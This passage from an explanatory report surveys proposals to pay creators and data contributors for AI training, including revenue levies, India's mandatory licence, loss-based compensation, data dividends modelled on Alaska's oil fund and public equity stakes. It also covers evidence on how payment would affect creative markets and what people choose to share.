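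Open Future has not proposed a rate or the size of the shares. A 1 per cent levy on €10 billion of European revenue would raise €100 million, less than a tenth of what private copying levies raised worldwide in 2024. Open Future also has not yet settled how to measure "deemed" access, which presumably applies to companies that build a model into another product, such as a search engine, without selling access to it separately.

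The French developer Mistral had called for a European content levy earlier in 2026. Open Future consulted Mistral and Black Forest Labs, which makes image generators, but takes sole responsibility for the plan. A developer might welcome a levy because it would reduce the risk of lawsuits over training data. A levy set as a percentage of revenue would also cost Mistral much less than it would cost American competitors that sell more in Europe, so Mistral's support is weak evidence of what those competitors would accept.

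The law professor Martin Senftleben would go further and remove all copyright obstacles to training. The EU's AI Act currently requires developers that sell in Europe to respect opt-outs wherever they train, and to describe the works they used. In *Win-Win*, Senftleben (2025) argues that these duties are likely to impede AI innovation. He would drop them and charge companies when they bring a finished product to market.

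One of Senftleben's reasons for paying authors is that AI products may take customers from the people whose work made those products possible. A levy on the products starts when that competition starts, and nobody has to prove what the developer copied. But it doesn't settle how to divide the money. Senftleben has suggested elsewhere that collecting societies could put it into social and cultural funds. These could support an illustrator who is losing commissions, whether or not any developer used her drawings. They would do nothing for someone whose posts were in the training data but who never sold any writing.

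### India's mandatory licence

India's Department for Promotion of Industry and Internal Trade proposed a mandatory licence in a working paper in December 2025. Developers could train on any work they had lawful access to, and creators could not refuse. Once developers earned money from a model, they would pay a share of their revenue at a rate set by a government-appointed committee.

The money would go through collecting societies to registered rightsholders. Open Future's Paul Keller objects, in Bot Populi's *who pays for the commons*, that the scheme ignores the wider information commons. His earlier *Beyond AI and copyright* called for a levy that would go beyond copyright and support the people who produce, preserve and share knowledge. Open Future's newer plan keeps part of this idea by giving a share to libraries and open projects, but most of the money goes to copyright holders.

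### Extended licences keep the right to refuse

An extended collective licence would also cover people who never joined a collecting society, but they could opt out, and the price would be negotiated. Axhamn (2025), in *Extended Collective Licensing for Use of Copyrighted Works for Machine Learning*, examines whether such a licence would suit AI training. The licence can work only if the law requires permission for training. EU copyright covers even temporary copies, such as those in a computer's working memory. It makes an exception for some technical copies, such as those a web browser makes, but Axhamn thinks the exception probably doesn't cover machine learning.

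The newer exception for text and data mining probably permits AI training unless the owner has opted out. A European collecting society would then have little to license except the works of people who had opted out, and they are the least likely to want a society to license their work by default. Axhamn also raises a competition law concern, because a society that licensed a whole field would be the only seller in it. Developers could still refuse to sign, so the licence would not be compulsory for anyone.

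| Proposal | What triggers payment | Amount | Who receives it | Can creators refuse? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open Future | Selling access to a model in the EU | A percentage of EU revenue from model access, not yet set | Rightsholders, authors and performers, through societies; libraries, open projects and public media | Only by restricting access to the work |
| Senftleben | Bringing an AI product to market | Not yet set | Authors, probably through collecting societies | No |
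| India's working paper | Earning money from a trained model | A share of revenue that a committee would set | Registered rightsholders | No |
| Extended collective licence | Signing the licence | Whatever the parties negotiate | Members and non-members | Yes, by opting out |

### Gans: paying only for losses

The economist Joshua Gans proposes a much narrower duty to pay. Under the proposal in his essay "Permission to Learn" (28 October 2026), developers could train on anything without permission. Once a model was on the market, creators whose losses exceeded a threshold could recover their lost profits, meaning what they would have earned if the AI had never existed minus what they actually earned. They could no longer claim statutory damages (the fixed sums per work that made Anthropic's settlement so large) for training copies.

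Several of Gans's books were in Books3, the pirated collection. He writes that he can't infer from this how useful they were in training or whether AI has reduced his sales.

If the threshold were $10,000, a novelist who would have earned $60,000 without AI but now earns $45,000 could claim $15,000. Another whose income fell from $20,000 to $12,000 would get nothing, although she lost a larger share of her income. If 100,000 illustrators each lost $5,000, developers would owe nothing for a combined loss of $500 million. Gans has not said where the threshold should be, and a lower one would leave fewer people out.

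The idea comes from Gans's economic model of copyright rules, in which compensation after the event can leave society better off than either full copyright or none. Developers avoid the cost of negotiating over every work, and creators keep producing because they expect compensation if AI does them serious harm. The model assumes that nobody can negotiate over large AI models, that everyone can see each creator's loss, and that developers pay in full once a loss passes a set threshold.

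In *Involuntary Credit*, the consultant Markus Brinsa (2026) argues that the model leaves out the hardest part. Brinsa imagines a novelist who suspects that an AI service has reduced her income. She would have to pay an expert to estimate her sales without AI before she received anything. Gans concedes that claims are costly and that smaller creators "may struggle to obtain what they are owed". If most of them gave up on claiming, creators would have less reason to keep working and developers less reason to prevent harmful outputs, so the model's benefits would disappear.

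Brinsa also worries about timing. A court could allow training as fair use, while compensation would need a new law from Congress. If Congress never passed one, creators would lose their claim over training and get nothing in return. This could easily happen. Gans has already filed a brief in the lawsuits against OpenAI, and on 30 October OpenAI included the brief among excerpts from 20 filings that support fair use.

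A society of novelists could share the cost of experts by claiming for all its members at once. After years of litigation, it would need a formula for dividing the winnings, and the scheme would look much more like a levy.

### Where lawmakers stand

In March 2026 the European Parliament called for fair payment for creators, but rejected a global licence that would let developers train in return for a flat-rate fee. Its position counts against Open Future's plan, although the percentage of revenue in that plan isn't quite a flat fee. The European Commission wants to improve creators' pay and make it easier for developers to get protected material. Its consultation on these aims ran from 29 September to 3 November, according to The Brussels Times' *EU probes copyright dilemmas from AI to live-event piracy in new consultation* (2026). The Commission has not yet proposed a law on payment.

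Germany is leading a group of EU governments that want new rules obliging AI companies to pay creators. The group grew from eleven governments on 17 November (Euronews, *Germany and 10 other EU countries urge new copyright rules*, 2026) to thirteen by 3 December (Satellifacts, *UE / Droit d'auteur*, 2026). They may not all want a levy, because a duty to pay could also mean compulsory licensing talks. The Commission would have to propose a copyright law, which would then need the support of at least 15 of the 27 governments, representing 65 per cent of the EU's population.

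The Australian government ruled out an exception for text and data mining in October 2025, and in July 2026 Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said that companies should not train AI on Australian work without the artist's control. In September a senator published confidential consultation documents that conflicted with this position. Information Age's *Government's secret AI copyright proposals exposed* (2026) describes two options in the documents. Under one, a developer that had signed deals with enough rights companies could train on all other unprotected Australian material. Under the other, it would sign with collecting societies, which would also license the work of non-members. Under both, creators who wanted to refuse would have to "digitally protect" their work.

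On 24 November a parliamentary committee recommended making it "easier and fairer" for creators to get paid by companies that train language models in Australia, with strong penalties for those that don't comply. Bansal (2026), in *AI is learning from creators' work*, notes that the committee did not explain how payment would work. The government expects to publish a draft law in early 2027. Shine Lawyers is investigating a class action against several developers. Bansal sees a tension between the two approaches, because a payment scheme would allow training to go ahead for a price, while the plaintiffs would argue that it needed consent.

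The committee's words "in Australia" could make the payments very small. Anthropic has signed a deal for a data centre in Queensland, but Information Age reports that the company is expected to run finished models there, not train new ones, unless copyright law changes. If developers had to pay only for training in Australia, they could keep training abroad and sell to Australians without paying. A charge on Australian sales would close this gap.

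India's licence is still only a proposal in a working paper. The Delhi High Court's interim order in the ANI case, which treated training as fair dealing, weakens creators' position. If that reasoning survives the appeal, creators will get paid for training only if Parliament passes a law or developers choose to buy licences.

### What rightsholders and developers would lose

The News/Media Alliance (2026) and other rightsholders' groups wrote to Albanese in October to oppose the leaked options. They argued that a compulsory pool would let developers take work without permission, lower the price that rightsholders could negotiate, and destroy the growing market for voluntary licences. Their point about price is convincing for books. HarperCollins could ask $5,000 a title because a developer wanted its permission. If a levy already covered the book, the developer would have no reason to pay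 more, except for clean files or early access.

The Digital Creators Coalition (2026), whose members range from individual creators to large businesses, warned that creators would receive a tiny fraction of what their work was worth and that Australia would breach its treaty obligations. The Berne Convention, the main copyright treaty, allows exceptions only if they don't conflict with the normal exploitation of a work. The treaty objection gets stronger as more developers buy training licences, because licensing then becomes part of normal exploitation.

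The voluntary market mostly pays large companies, and they have the most to lose from a levy. A poet whose publisher has no AI deal currently gets nothing when her work is used for training and can seldom enforce a refusal, so she would probably be better off with a small payment. An illustrator has more reason to object because she needs a public portfolio to attract clients. Open Future suggests that creators use paywalls, but a paywall would protect her only if she gave up much of her visibility.

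Developers complain that they would pay a levy regardless of what they used. If the levy were a single percentage, a company that trained mainly on books it had bought would pay the same rate as one that scraped everything. A company that already had a contract with News Corp could also pay twice, unless the rules let it deduct the contract fee. India's technology industry body, Nasscom, dissented from the government's working paper and asked for a text and data mining exception. An OpenAI executive reportedly told the newspaper *The Australian* that the company wasn't ready to discuss training models in Australia without a way past the copyright barriers. The head of the music society APRA AMCOS replied, "Tell us what you need and we'll negotiate a price."

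A radio station with a blanket licence also pays the same fee whichever songs it plays, and accepts this because counting every use would cost more. An AI levy could avoid the worst cases if the law exempted developers that can show they trained only on licensed or public-domain material. Open Future's condition that a model must have learned from publicly available content partly does this, but nearly every large language model meets it.

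Fagan (2026) would limit any compulsory licence much more tightly, allowing a standard licence only when material has demonstrable value for training, its owners would rationally withdraw it if nobody paid, and voluntary deals fail because of transaction costs or other obstacles to bargaining. Some specialist publications might pass this test, but restaurant reviews would fail because people keep posting them for free. The test makes sense if payment is meant to keep material available, but someone who thinks contributors deserve a share for past work would have no reason to accept it.

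### Who would still get nothing

Collecting societies pay people who join and report their work. People who post online could join if the society let them, but they have little reason to. The "learnright", a proposed exclusive right over machine learning, would also depend on registration. According to RightsTech's *Could a 'Learnright' Be the Solution to the AI vs. Copyright Question?*, the proposers of the right assume that many creators, perhaps most, would not bother to register.

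People who write posts would be right not to register them. If a fund shared €100 million equally across 15 trillion tokens, a 1,000-token post would earn about two-thirds of a cent. Someone with 500 posts would get a little over €3 before costs, which wouldn't be worth the time spent listing them. A collecting society would therefore reasonably leave these people out, but developers would still pay the levy for a model trained on their posts. Unless the law reserved a share for people who write posts, registered novelists and publishers would collect the money that those posts had helped to raise.

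Levies based on copyright also miss contributions that copyright doesn't protect, such as location records and brain scans. Morrow warns in *Australia's new copyright laws make AI companies pay* (2026) that much First Nations cultural knowledge falls outside copyright too. If a model were trained on a community's stories, the anthropologist who wrote them down could be the only person with a claim.

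Creative Commons' *Key Issues* (2026), its outline for the Commission's consultation, proposes a levy that would go to a general fund for open information, with no individual right to payment. Open Future's share for libraries and open projects would work similarly, and either could reach Wikipedia's editors indirectly by paying for the servers and tools they use. People who answer questions on Reddit have no comparable institution. Paying Reddit on their behalf would only add to what it already earns from their writing, so including them would probably require paying them as members of the public.

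## Could a data dividend pay everyone?

Most supporters of a data dividend now want to pay people as members of the public, so nobody would have to register a post or prove what it was worth. The idea began as a plan to pay each person a wage for their own data.

### From a data wage to a data tax

The computer scientist Jaron Lanier argued in *Who Owns the Future?* (2013) that people should earn money from what they contribute online. He and four economists made the economic case in a short paper, *Should We Treat Data as Labor?* (Arrieta-Ibarra, Goff and colleagues, 2018). A few large platforms take in most people's data and face little competition for it, so they can pay for it with free services however much it is worth to them, just as the only employer in a town can keep wages low. Economists call this monopsony. People also have no reason to supply better data, since they would earn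 nothing extra.

In *Should we treat data as labor?*, a follow-up for Brookings, Lanier and Weyl suggest giving users ownership of their data and creating "data labor unions" to bargain for them, certify the quality of their data and call strikes. They also raise the possibility of a minimum data wage.

In *Is Data Labor?* (2024), the philosopher Julian Jonker thinks the comparison between data and labour is half right. Most data contributions aren't work in the everyday sense, because they matter much less in people's lives than a job does. But labour law exists largely because workers bargain from a weak position, and platform users do too, since it is hard to leave a network that all your friends use. Jonker concludes that the law should make it easier for users to form data unions and to strike. A strike over AI training would still be difficult to win, because developers could use other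 people's posts instead.

No government has set a minimum data wage, and only hired data workers earn anything like one.

In February 2019, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, told the legislature that consumers should "share in the wealth that is created from their data", and asked his staff to design a "Data Dividend". StateScoop reported that month that the plan had little detail and that its supporters had not yet found a legislator to sponsor a bill. A 2024 Los Angeles Times column, *Newsom and lawmakers bow to Google, sticking it to the news industry*, concluded that nothing had come of it. A later bill, which also failed, would have charged the largest advertising platforms a "data extract fee" and raised about $1 billion a year, mostly for reporters' salaries and schools. Newsom regarded the fee as a tax, and settled for a deal in which Google and the state promised nearly $250 million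 for journalism over five years.

The California Data Dividends Working Group, an unofficial group of researchers, wrote the *Data Dividends Working Paper* (2020). That paper led to the Berggruen Institute's *A data dividend that works* (2021), in which Yakov Feygin and his co-authors propose taxing companies' Californian revenue at a rate that depends on how many users' data they store. A threshold would exempt companies that hold little data. They chose revenue over profit because many data companies give up profits for years to gain market share.

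The plan pays no cash to individuals. Because data is valuable mainly in bulk, the group thought of it as "our data" instead of "my data". It considered two kinds of individual payment and rejected both. Equal payments from a tax that raised $1.31 billion, a tenth of California's corporate tax revenue at the time, would give each resident about $33 a year. Payments based on each person's contribution would depend on unreliable measurements and might tempt poorer people to give up their privacy for money.

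The group preferred to spend the money on public services, such as education and internet access, or on "baby bonds", which are savings accounts that the state opens at birth. It cited a version that would give at least $50,000 to each child in the poorest quarter of families. California has about 400,000 births a year, so this would cost around $5 billion a year, nearly four times what the tax would raise. The group did not propose a tax rate, and California never adopted the plan.

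A wage for data and an equal payment to citizens rest on different claims about why people are owed money. If people are owed money because they supplied data, then a blogger in Kenya should get some, and a Californian who never goes online should not. An equal payment treats the data as something the public made together, so the Californian would get a share, but the Kenyan blogger would not unless the scheme also paid people abroad.

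In *If AI businesses use your content or data*, the creative platform HITRECORD argues for paying people according to their contribution, because equal shares would be tiny and give nobody a reason to do better work. Its model is YouTube, which passes roughly half of its advertising revenue to video creators. YouTube can do this because it knows what each video earned. HITRECORD accepts that no AI company can yet trace an answer to its sources in the same way.

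### What an equal share would be worth

A 1 per cent government levy on $100 billion of AI revenue would raise $1 billion, enough to pay 5 billion internet users 20 cents each or a million authors $1,000 each.

Actual revenue is of the same order of magnitude. In spring 2026 OpenAI was taking in about $2 billion a month, and Anthropic's sales were running at more than $30 billion a year. Together they were earning about $54 billion a year, and both have probably grown considerably since. The table applies four rates to the $54 billion. The lowest is the share of revenue that the Cali Fund asks companies to contribute, and the two highest are the bottom and top of the range that Mather Economics thought publishers could get from collective licensing.

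| Rate | Raised per year | Each of 5 billion internet users | Each of 1 million authors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | $54 million | 1 cent | $54 |
| 1% | $540 million | 11 cents | $540 |
| 15% | $8.1 billion | $1.62 | $8,100 |
| 35% | $18.9 billion | $3.78 | $18,900 |

Even a 35 per cent charge, which might well drive some developers out of business, would give each internet user less than four dollars a year. Split among a million authors, the same money would change many of their lives. But someone would have to choose them, and those left out would be the people collecting societies already miss.

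A single country could pay more per person by sharing the money only among its own people. Raghavan and Schneier (2023) proposed in *The AI Dividend* that large technology companies pay a fee on generative AI, with the proceeds going to the American public. If the whole $18.9 billion went to 340 million Americans, each would get about $56. But much of the revenue and much of the data come from abroad.

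These sums are small because AI revenue is still small compared with the number of people who might share it. If that revenue grew to $5 trillion a year, a 15 per cent charge would pay each internet user $150, a significant sum in a poor country. So a data dividend makes more sense as a claim on future wealth than as a payment for past posts. Until then, a fund could save the money instead of sending cheques that cost more to deliver than they are worth.

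### Alaska's oil dividend

Alaska used its oil money to pay residents a dividend. In 1976 its voters amended the state constitution to put at least a quarter of the state's oil and mineral royalties into a permanent fund. The legislature can spend the fund's investment earnings but not its principal. The first deposit was $734,000. By 2026 the fund held $91.9 billion, according to Alaska News' *Permanent Fund sends $3.8 billion to the state* (2026).

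Since 1982 Alaska has paid part of the earnings of its Permanent Fund to residents in equal amounts. The payment was $3,284 in 2022, $1,312 in 2023, $1,702 in 2024 and $1,000 in 2025. For 2026 the legislature set it at $1,000, plus $200 for energy costs, for nearly 600,000 people (*Alaska to Pay Nearly 600,000 Residents $1,000 PFD Plus $200 Energy Relief*, 2026). The office that handles applications costs roughly $10 million a year, between 1 and 2 per cent of what it pays out, not counting the cost of investing the fund. Collecting societies, which have to identify songs and count plays, keep 9 to 16 per cent, while Alaska only has to check that people live there.

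The dividend is very popular. In 1999, 83 per cent of voters rejected a proposal to use some of the fund's earnings for government spending. But Governor Bill Walker vetoed about half of the dividend in 2016, and the next year the state's Supreme Court ruled that the legislature must approve the payment each year like any other spending. The fund's earnings account now pays for both the dividend and a large part of the state budget (Alaska News, *Alaska's Permanent Fund had a banner year*, 2026). The fund sent the state $3.8 billion in its latest financial year, about two-thirds of the revenue that legislators can spend freely.

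Keithley (2026) estimates in *PFD cuts leave money on the table* that a formula in state law would have paid about $3,900 in 2026. Keithley campaigns for the full dividend and calls the cut a tax that falls hardest on poorer families. The California researchers feared instead that legislators would cut schools to protect a popular dividend. In recent years, Alaska has more often cut the dividend than protected it. Both risks arise because the dividend and public services compete for the same money, and a data dividend would face them too. Alaska's experience also suggests that a dividend can survive for decades while its size depends on each year's budget.

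Alaska's fund would be very hard to copy. It holds about $153,000 for each person who receives a dividend. To pay every American $1,200 a year from investments that yield 5 per cent, a national fund would need about $8 trillion. Paying the same dividend directly from AI revenue would take $408 billion a year, more than seven times the combined $54 billion. Alaska also owned the oil, so nobody disputed its right to charge for it, whereas a government would have to tax AI training to raise money from it.

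### Selling data directly

Some organisations have tried to get people paid for their data without waiting for a law. Datacoup, a New York start-up, offered users about $8 a month for access to their social media accounts and card transactions, and closed in 2019. Andrew Yang, a former presidential candidate, founded the Data Dividend Project in 2020 to bargain for its members as a group, but it never got the big platforms to pay them.

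Cooperatives have lasted better when they offered something other than money. The Swiss non-profit cooperative MIDATA lets members store their medical data and decide which researchers can use it, and acts as a broker between them. It pays members no cash. Stanford HAI's *Data cooperatives could give us more power over our data* gives other examples, including a pool of data from ride-hailing drivers and groups in Taiwan that own the readings from pollution sensors. The Taiwanese data has helped people reduce pollution, which is probably worth more to them than a share of the data's sale price.

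In *Data marketplaces can increase the willingness to share social media data*, Alizadeh and Gilardi (2025) studied how much people would ask for their data. They ran two survey experiments, each with 1,250 Americans who had posted on X, formerly Twitter, more than four times in the past year. They asked a control group to donate a copy of their X data. Others could sell it, either to one buyer or on a marketplace with many buyers, and gave the lowest price they would accept.

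To encourage honest answers, the researchers used a method that doesn't reward exaggeration. A computer draws a random price, and you sell at that price if it is at least as high as the one you named. If you would accept 40 cents but ask for 80, and the computer draws 60, you miss a sale you wanted. The marketplace version also required at least 25 buyers to accept your price.

In the first experiment, 67 per cent of participants were willing to hand over their data, compared with 62 per cent in the second. Offering money raised willingness by 12 to 25 percentage points over donation, and people were 6.8 points more likely to sell on the marketplace than to a single buyer. About 64 per cent of marketplace participants named a price within the suggested range of 25 cents to about $2. Earlier studies had offered $5 to $10. Participants were slightly less willing to sell to companies than to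 university researchers, but the difference could have been due to chance. A tool that removed sensitive information made no significant difference.

These prices are a poor guide to what data contributors deserve. Participants knew the price range in advance, and anyone who held out for $5 had no chance of selling. Selling to 25 buyers at 50 cents each would also bring in $12.50, more than the earlier studies paid. The companies in the second experiment were small and medium-sized, and the offer didn't mention a large developer training a chatbot. At the end, participants learned that nobody would take their data, so the experiment can't show how many would have gone through with the sale. And people may accept 50 cents because nobody has offered them more, which is the imbalance that advocates of treating data as labour criticize.

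### Should privacy have a price?

The American digital rights group EFF objects in principle to paying people for their personal data. It regards privacy as a right, like free speech, and argues that payment would turn it into a commodity. The poorest people would be most tempted to sell, so a market would divide society into privacy "haves" and "have-nots". Payments would also be small, since Facebook's revenue in 2019 was only about $7 per user each quarter. And the market price of personal information can be far below the harm it can do. EFF found companies selling lists of a thousand people with conditions such as depression for $79, or about eight cents a person.

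The EU's data protection board took a similar position in 2024, when it told large platforms that personal data is not "a tradeable commodity", according to the Law Society of Ireland's *Personal data is not a tradeable commodity, says EDPB*.

This is a strong objection to Datacoup's $8 a month, and it applies to training data that contains medical records, private messages or location histories. It is weaker for a restaurant review, which the writer published for strangers to read. It mostly does not apply to an equal payment to all residents, because someone who had never used Facebook would get the same cheque and nobody would have to give up privacy to receive it.

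An equal payment could still affect privacy indirectly, because a government that depends on a data tax has a reason to let companies keep collecting data, much as Alaska's legislature has an interest in drilling. The California researchers hoped that a tax on each user would instead encourage companies to keep data only when they needed it. If it did, revenue would shrink, and a legislature would have to choose between privacy and the dividend.

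### Owning a share of AI companies

In 2026 the debate moved from charging AI companies to owning part of them. In October, Anthropic said it would commit 5 per cent of its shares to a new public benefit fund. Reuters' *Anthropic's public benefit fund and how it compares* (2026) compares the fund with other large philanthropic efforts. OpenAI had already put equity to charitable use in October 2025, when its nonprofit foundation received about 26 per cent of the company in a restructuring.

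A 5 per cent stake in a company is worth $50 billion for every $1 trillion of the company's value. A fund that sold the shares gradually and spent 5 per cent of the money each year would have $2.5 billion a year to spend, or 50 cents for each internet user. That is more than they would each get from a 1 per cent charge on the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic. The stake would gain value if AI became much more profitable, and no government would have to pass a law or collect a tax. But the stake would also lose value if the share price fell, and because the gift is voluntary, the company would decide how much to give.

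Others think the public is entitled to a stake in AI. In spring 2026 OpenAI proposed a public wealth fund that would give every American citizen a share in the growth from AI. Senator Bernie Sanders then called for the public to own 50 per cent stakes in the large AI companies. Vincent, who co-wrote the California plan, lists Sanders's critics in *AI Dividends Without Taxing Compute, Automation, or Equity* (2026), including the *Washington Post*'s editorial board, the libertarian Cato Institute and the investor David Sacks. They mostly objected to government ownership of companies. Economists also worry that, depending on the design, such a tax could reduce investment and growth. Another problem is that the state, as a shareholder, would lose money whenever it regulated its own companies strictly.

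Whether these payments count as sharing with data contributors depends on the reason for them. Berggruen and Gardels, in *Universal Basic Capital*, want everyone to own part of the AI economy because wages may no longer spread prosperity as they used to. That reason would apply equally if developers had bought all their training data. Contributors would receive the money as citizens who may lose their jobs, regardless of what they had posted. A charitable fund has even less connection to data contributions. It might do more good by funding malaria research than by sending each person 50 cents, but contributors would have no grounds to complain if it did, because a gift doesn't acknowledge that they are owed anything.

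Vincent's own proposal would tax the share of a highly capable AI system's profits that is presumed to come from data the public made. The developer could reduce the tax by proving that it had licensed its data and that the licensed data accounted for the system's abilities. In his example, a system earns $10 billion in excess profits and the presumed share is half, so the tax applies to $5 billion. If the developer can account for half of the data's contribution, the tax applies to $2.5 billion. A developer that had fairly acquired all its data would owe close to nothing, whereas an equity fund would take the same stake from it as from a company that had scraped the whole web.

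The difficulty is proving how much each kind of data contributes to a model. Developers would have to run experiments that remove kinds of data and measure how much worse the model performs, and auditors would have to judge the results. This is more realistic than tracing individual posts, but companies would have an incentive to design the experiments in their favour, and Vincent acknowledges that the scheme would fail if companies captured the auditors.

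Huang and Siddarth suggest connecting ownership with contribution more directly, by giving individuals or communities a share in a model if they supplied data for fine-tuning it. This could suit a group like Te Hiku Media, but not people whose posts developers already have.

National borders are the remaining problem for all the public schemes. The data came from around the world, so Vincent would prefer a single global fund, but he expects national or regional funds that set aside part of their money for global public goods. An American fund would pay a retired Texan who never posted anything, while a Kenyan blogger whose writing helped train the models would get only what treaties set aside for the rest of the world.

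## How would payment change the market for creative work and for AI?

Payment would affect contributors' incomes, what customers buy, which companies can afford to train models, and what people are willing to share. In some markets, it could cause creators to lose the customers they still have.

### A photo site that pays for data

*Paying Creators for Training Data Can Increase AI Displacement* (Luo, Manzoor and colleagues, 2026) uses an economic model to show how this could happen on a site like Shutterstock, which sells photographers' pictures alongside an image generator trained on them. The modeled site has two photographers, one better than the other. Each has to cover the cost of staying on the site and gets a fixed share of what her own pictures earn. A photograph is worth most to customers who like that photographer's style, while the generator can match anyone's taste. The site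 sets one price for all photographs and another for generated images. The model also assumes that the generator can't earn anything without training on the photographers' pictures, and that a photographer who leaves takes her data with her.

Without payment, photographers who sell on the site must let it train on their pictures for free. With payment, they can refuse, and those who agree split a share of the generator's revenue equally. The table scales up one of the paper's numerical examples to 1,000 customers. A picture by the better photographer is worth up to $70 to a customer, one by the weaker photographer up to $40, and a generated image $55 to every customer. Photographers get 30 per cent of the revenue. The customers' gain is what the pictures are worth to them minus what they pay.

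| | Before the generator | Generator, no payment | Generator, payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price of a photograph | $27.50 | $35.10 | $62.50 |
| Price of a generated image | – | $55 | $55 |
| Weaker photographer's customers | 125 | 49 | 0 |
| Better photographer's customers | 425 | 349 | 75 |
| Generator's customers | – | 602 | 925 |
| Weaker photographer's income | $1,031 | $516 | $7,631 |
| Better photographer's income | $3,506 | $3,675 | $9,038 |
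| Site's income | $10,588 | $42,892 | $38,894 |
| Customers' gain | $9,813 | $6,209 | $281 |

Without payment, the weaker photographer stays only if she earns $516 from sales to cover her costs, so the site keeps photographs cheap enough for 49 people to buy hers. With payment, her share of the generator's revenue is nearly 15 times that amount, so she stays even if nobody buys her pictures. The site then raises the price of a photograph to $62.50, which is more than hers are worth to anyone. Most customers switch to generated images, even though the generator is no better or cheaper than before. The site earns more per sale from generated images than it did from photographs at $35.10.

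Both photographers earn more from supplying data than they lose in sales. Customers lose nearly all of their gain, because photographs cost $27 more and a generated image costs exactly what it is worth to them. Total surplus, the sum of everyone's gains after costs, still rises by about 5 per cent, because more customers get a picture that suits their taste. The site loses about $4,000, so in this example it would pay photographers only if the law required it to. If photographers' costs were higher, the site might pay voluntarily, because keeping up the weaker photographer's sales would cost it more.

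Payment makes a bigger difference as AI improves. Without payment, the site raises the price of generated images and keeps all the extra money, while the photographers' sales and incomes stay the same. With payment, photographs stop selling once a generated image is worth $70, and each photographer gets $10,500 a year for her data if the table's figures are annual.

### When the result fails

The result depends heavily on photographers being able to withdraw their data. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that a site with permanent rights to old pictures would have less reason to protect photographers' sales, even without payment. Most AI developers are in that position with the data they have already used. OpenAI doesn't set the price of novels either. If a novelist's readers turn to a chatbot, payment would probably compensate for the lost sales rather than cause them.

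The number of creators on a site matters too. A site with two photographers needs to keep both, but a site with hundreds of thousands wouldn't change its prices to keep one. Each photographer on the larger site would also get a much smaller share of the revenue. At the four cents an image estimated earlier for Shutterstock's fund, payment might not persuade anyone to stay.

The weaker photographer can also win back customers if the generator is hard to use. When customers have to try many prompts, the site has to charge less for generated images, and if they need enough prompts, it earns more by selling her photographs as well. Paying photographers by contribution instead of equally has a smaller effect. In the example, it would move about $2,100 from the weaker photographer to the better one, and customers would still buy the same things. But if the weaker photographer's data did little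 to improve the generator, her payment might no longer cover her costs.

The model assumes that customers don't care whether a person made a picture, but a newspaper that needs a photograph of a flood can't use a generated one. News photographers would therefore be better protected than people who sell pictures of office meetings. The model also leaves out the creation of new work, and Luo and colleagues say they don't know whether data payments would keep creators producing after their sales disappeared.

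A law that requires payment could raise creators' incomes while reducing sales of human-made work. Someone who thinks illustrators are owed a share of the gains could accept that, but it should worry anyone who wants payment to keep illustrators working for clients.

### Which developers could afford it

In *The Most Expensive Part of an LLM should be its Training Data*, Nikhil Kandpal and Colin Raffel estimate what it would have cost to pay people to write the training data of 64 language models released between 2016 and 2024. Even at low wages, it would have cost 10 to 1,000 times as much as training the models. For a model that cost $100 million to train, that would be $1 billion to $100 billion. The upper figure is nearly twice the $54 billion a year that OpenAI and Anthropic were earning together in spring 2026.

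These figures show how much unpaid work goes into a model, but they are a poor guide to what a developer should pay. They measure the cost of replacing the data, and no developer would hire people to rewrite the whole web, including its duplicate pages and abandoned blogs. Developers could also share the cost, because the same text can train all their models.

How a payment is calculated would affect competition as much as its size. A flat fee of $20 million would have cost OpenAI less than a thousandth of its yearly revenue in spring 2026, but a start-up that earned $5 million would have owed four times its revenue. At 1 per cent of revenue, OpenAI would have paid about $240 million and the start-up $50,000. Large developers should therefore prefer flat fees, and lump sums are common in the deals they have signed. Jia and colleagues found that OpenAI was the buyer in 24 of the 73 public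 deals they collected, and that only three of the 73 involved recurring payments. The 15 deals with published prices totalled $677 million, an average of about $45 million each. A few very large deals probably raise that average, but few start-ups or universities could pay even a tenth of it.

Samuelson objects that start-ups would have to pay for data that older companies took for free. This objection is stronger now because the older companies can use their existing models to generate some of the training data for their next ones.

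Developers that give their models away have no sales from which to pay a percentage. Publishers would also have good reason to charge them more or refuse them a licence, because once a model's weights are public, every company can benefit from a publisher's books without buying its own licence. An exemption for free models, as Open Future proposes for its levy, would solve these problems for universities. Under voluntary licensing, universities have no such protection and may have to rely on legal exceptions for research.

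AI developers can also avoid unlicensed text. In 2025 Kandpal, Raffel and others released the Common Pile, eight terabytes of public-domain and openly licensed text. The 7-billion-parameter models they trained on it performed about as well as Meta's models of the same size from 2023. That is good enough for a lot of research, but a company would struggle to sell a model two years behind.

### What people share once AI uses it

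Contributors may also share less when they learn that AI companies use their work. The best evidence comes from Unsplash, a site where photographers give their pictures away. In the summer of 2020, Unsplash released a dataset of 25,000 images for AI training. *Strategic Behavior and AI Training Data* (Peukert et al., 2024) compared photographers whose pictures were in the dataset with those whose pictures weren't. The two groups had behaved similarly before the release. Afterwards, the photographers in the dataset were more likely to leave the site, and those who stayed uploaded less.

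In a later version of the paper, from May 2025, the estimated fall in uploads is about 37 per cent. Esade's *How AI could discourage the creativity it depends on*, a summary from the business school where one of the researchers works, gives about 40 per cent. The fall got steeper after the image generator Stable Diffusion came out in August 2022, and it was larger among professionals and people with more pictures in the dataset. These photographers posted no more on Instagram than before, so they had not simply moved their work there. The researchers estimate that, over three years, the dataset's release reduced the variety of new images on Unsplash by about 4 per cent and increased repetition by 2.5 per cent.

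The comparison is good because Unsplash, not the photographers, chose whose work was in the dataset. But the researchers didn't ask people why they had cut back. Photographers in the dataset were three times more likely to join Unsplash+, a paid service that keeps pictures out of AI training. Unsplash+ also pays photographers, so they may have joined for the money or for control over their work. These photographers also knew that a particular dataset contained their work. Most people whose posts developers have scraped never find out, and may not change their behaviour.

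Stack Overflow, where programmers answer one another's questions, has faced a different problem. Maria del Rio-Chanona and colleagues (2024) found that activity there fell by about 25 per cent within six months of ChatGPT's release, compared with similar Russian and Chinese sites whose users had less access to it. Most likely, people asked the chatbot instead. Paying people for their answers wouldn't bring those questions back to the site.

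Paying a site can also annoy the people who write for it. When Stack Overflow announced a deal with OpenAI in May 2024, some users tried to delete or deface their answers in protest, and the company suspended accounts. The users had written the answers for other programmers under an open licence, and the company received the money.

Many website owners have blocked AI companies. Shayne Longpre and colleagues (2024) studied C4, a widely used collection of web text, and found that within a year owners had closed off more than 28 per cent of the text from its most important and actively maintained sources. Some of those owners would presumably reopen their sites for a fee, so payment could increase the supply of data from news publishers and large forums even if it did nothing for individual writers.

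### Would people still contribute for free?

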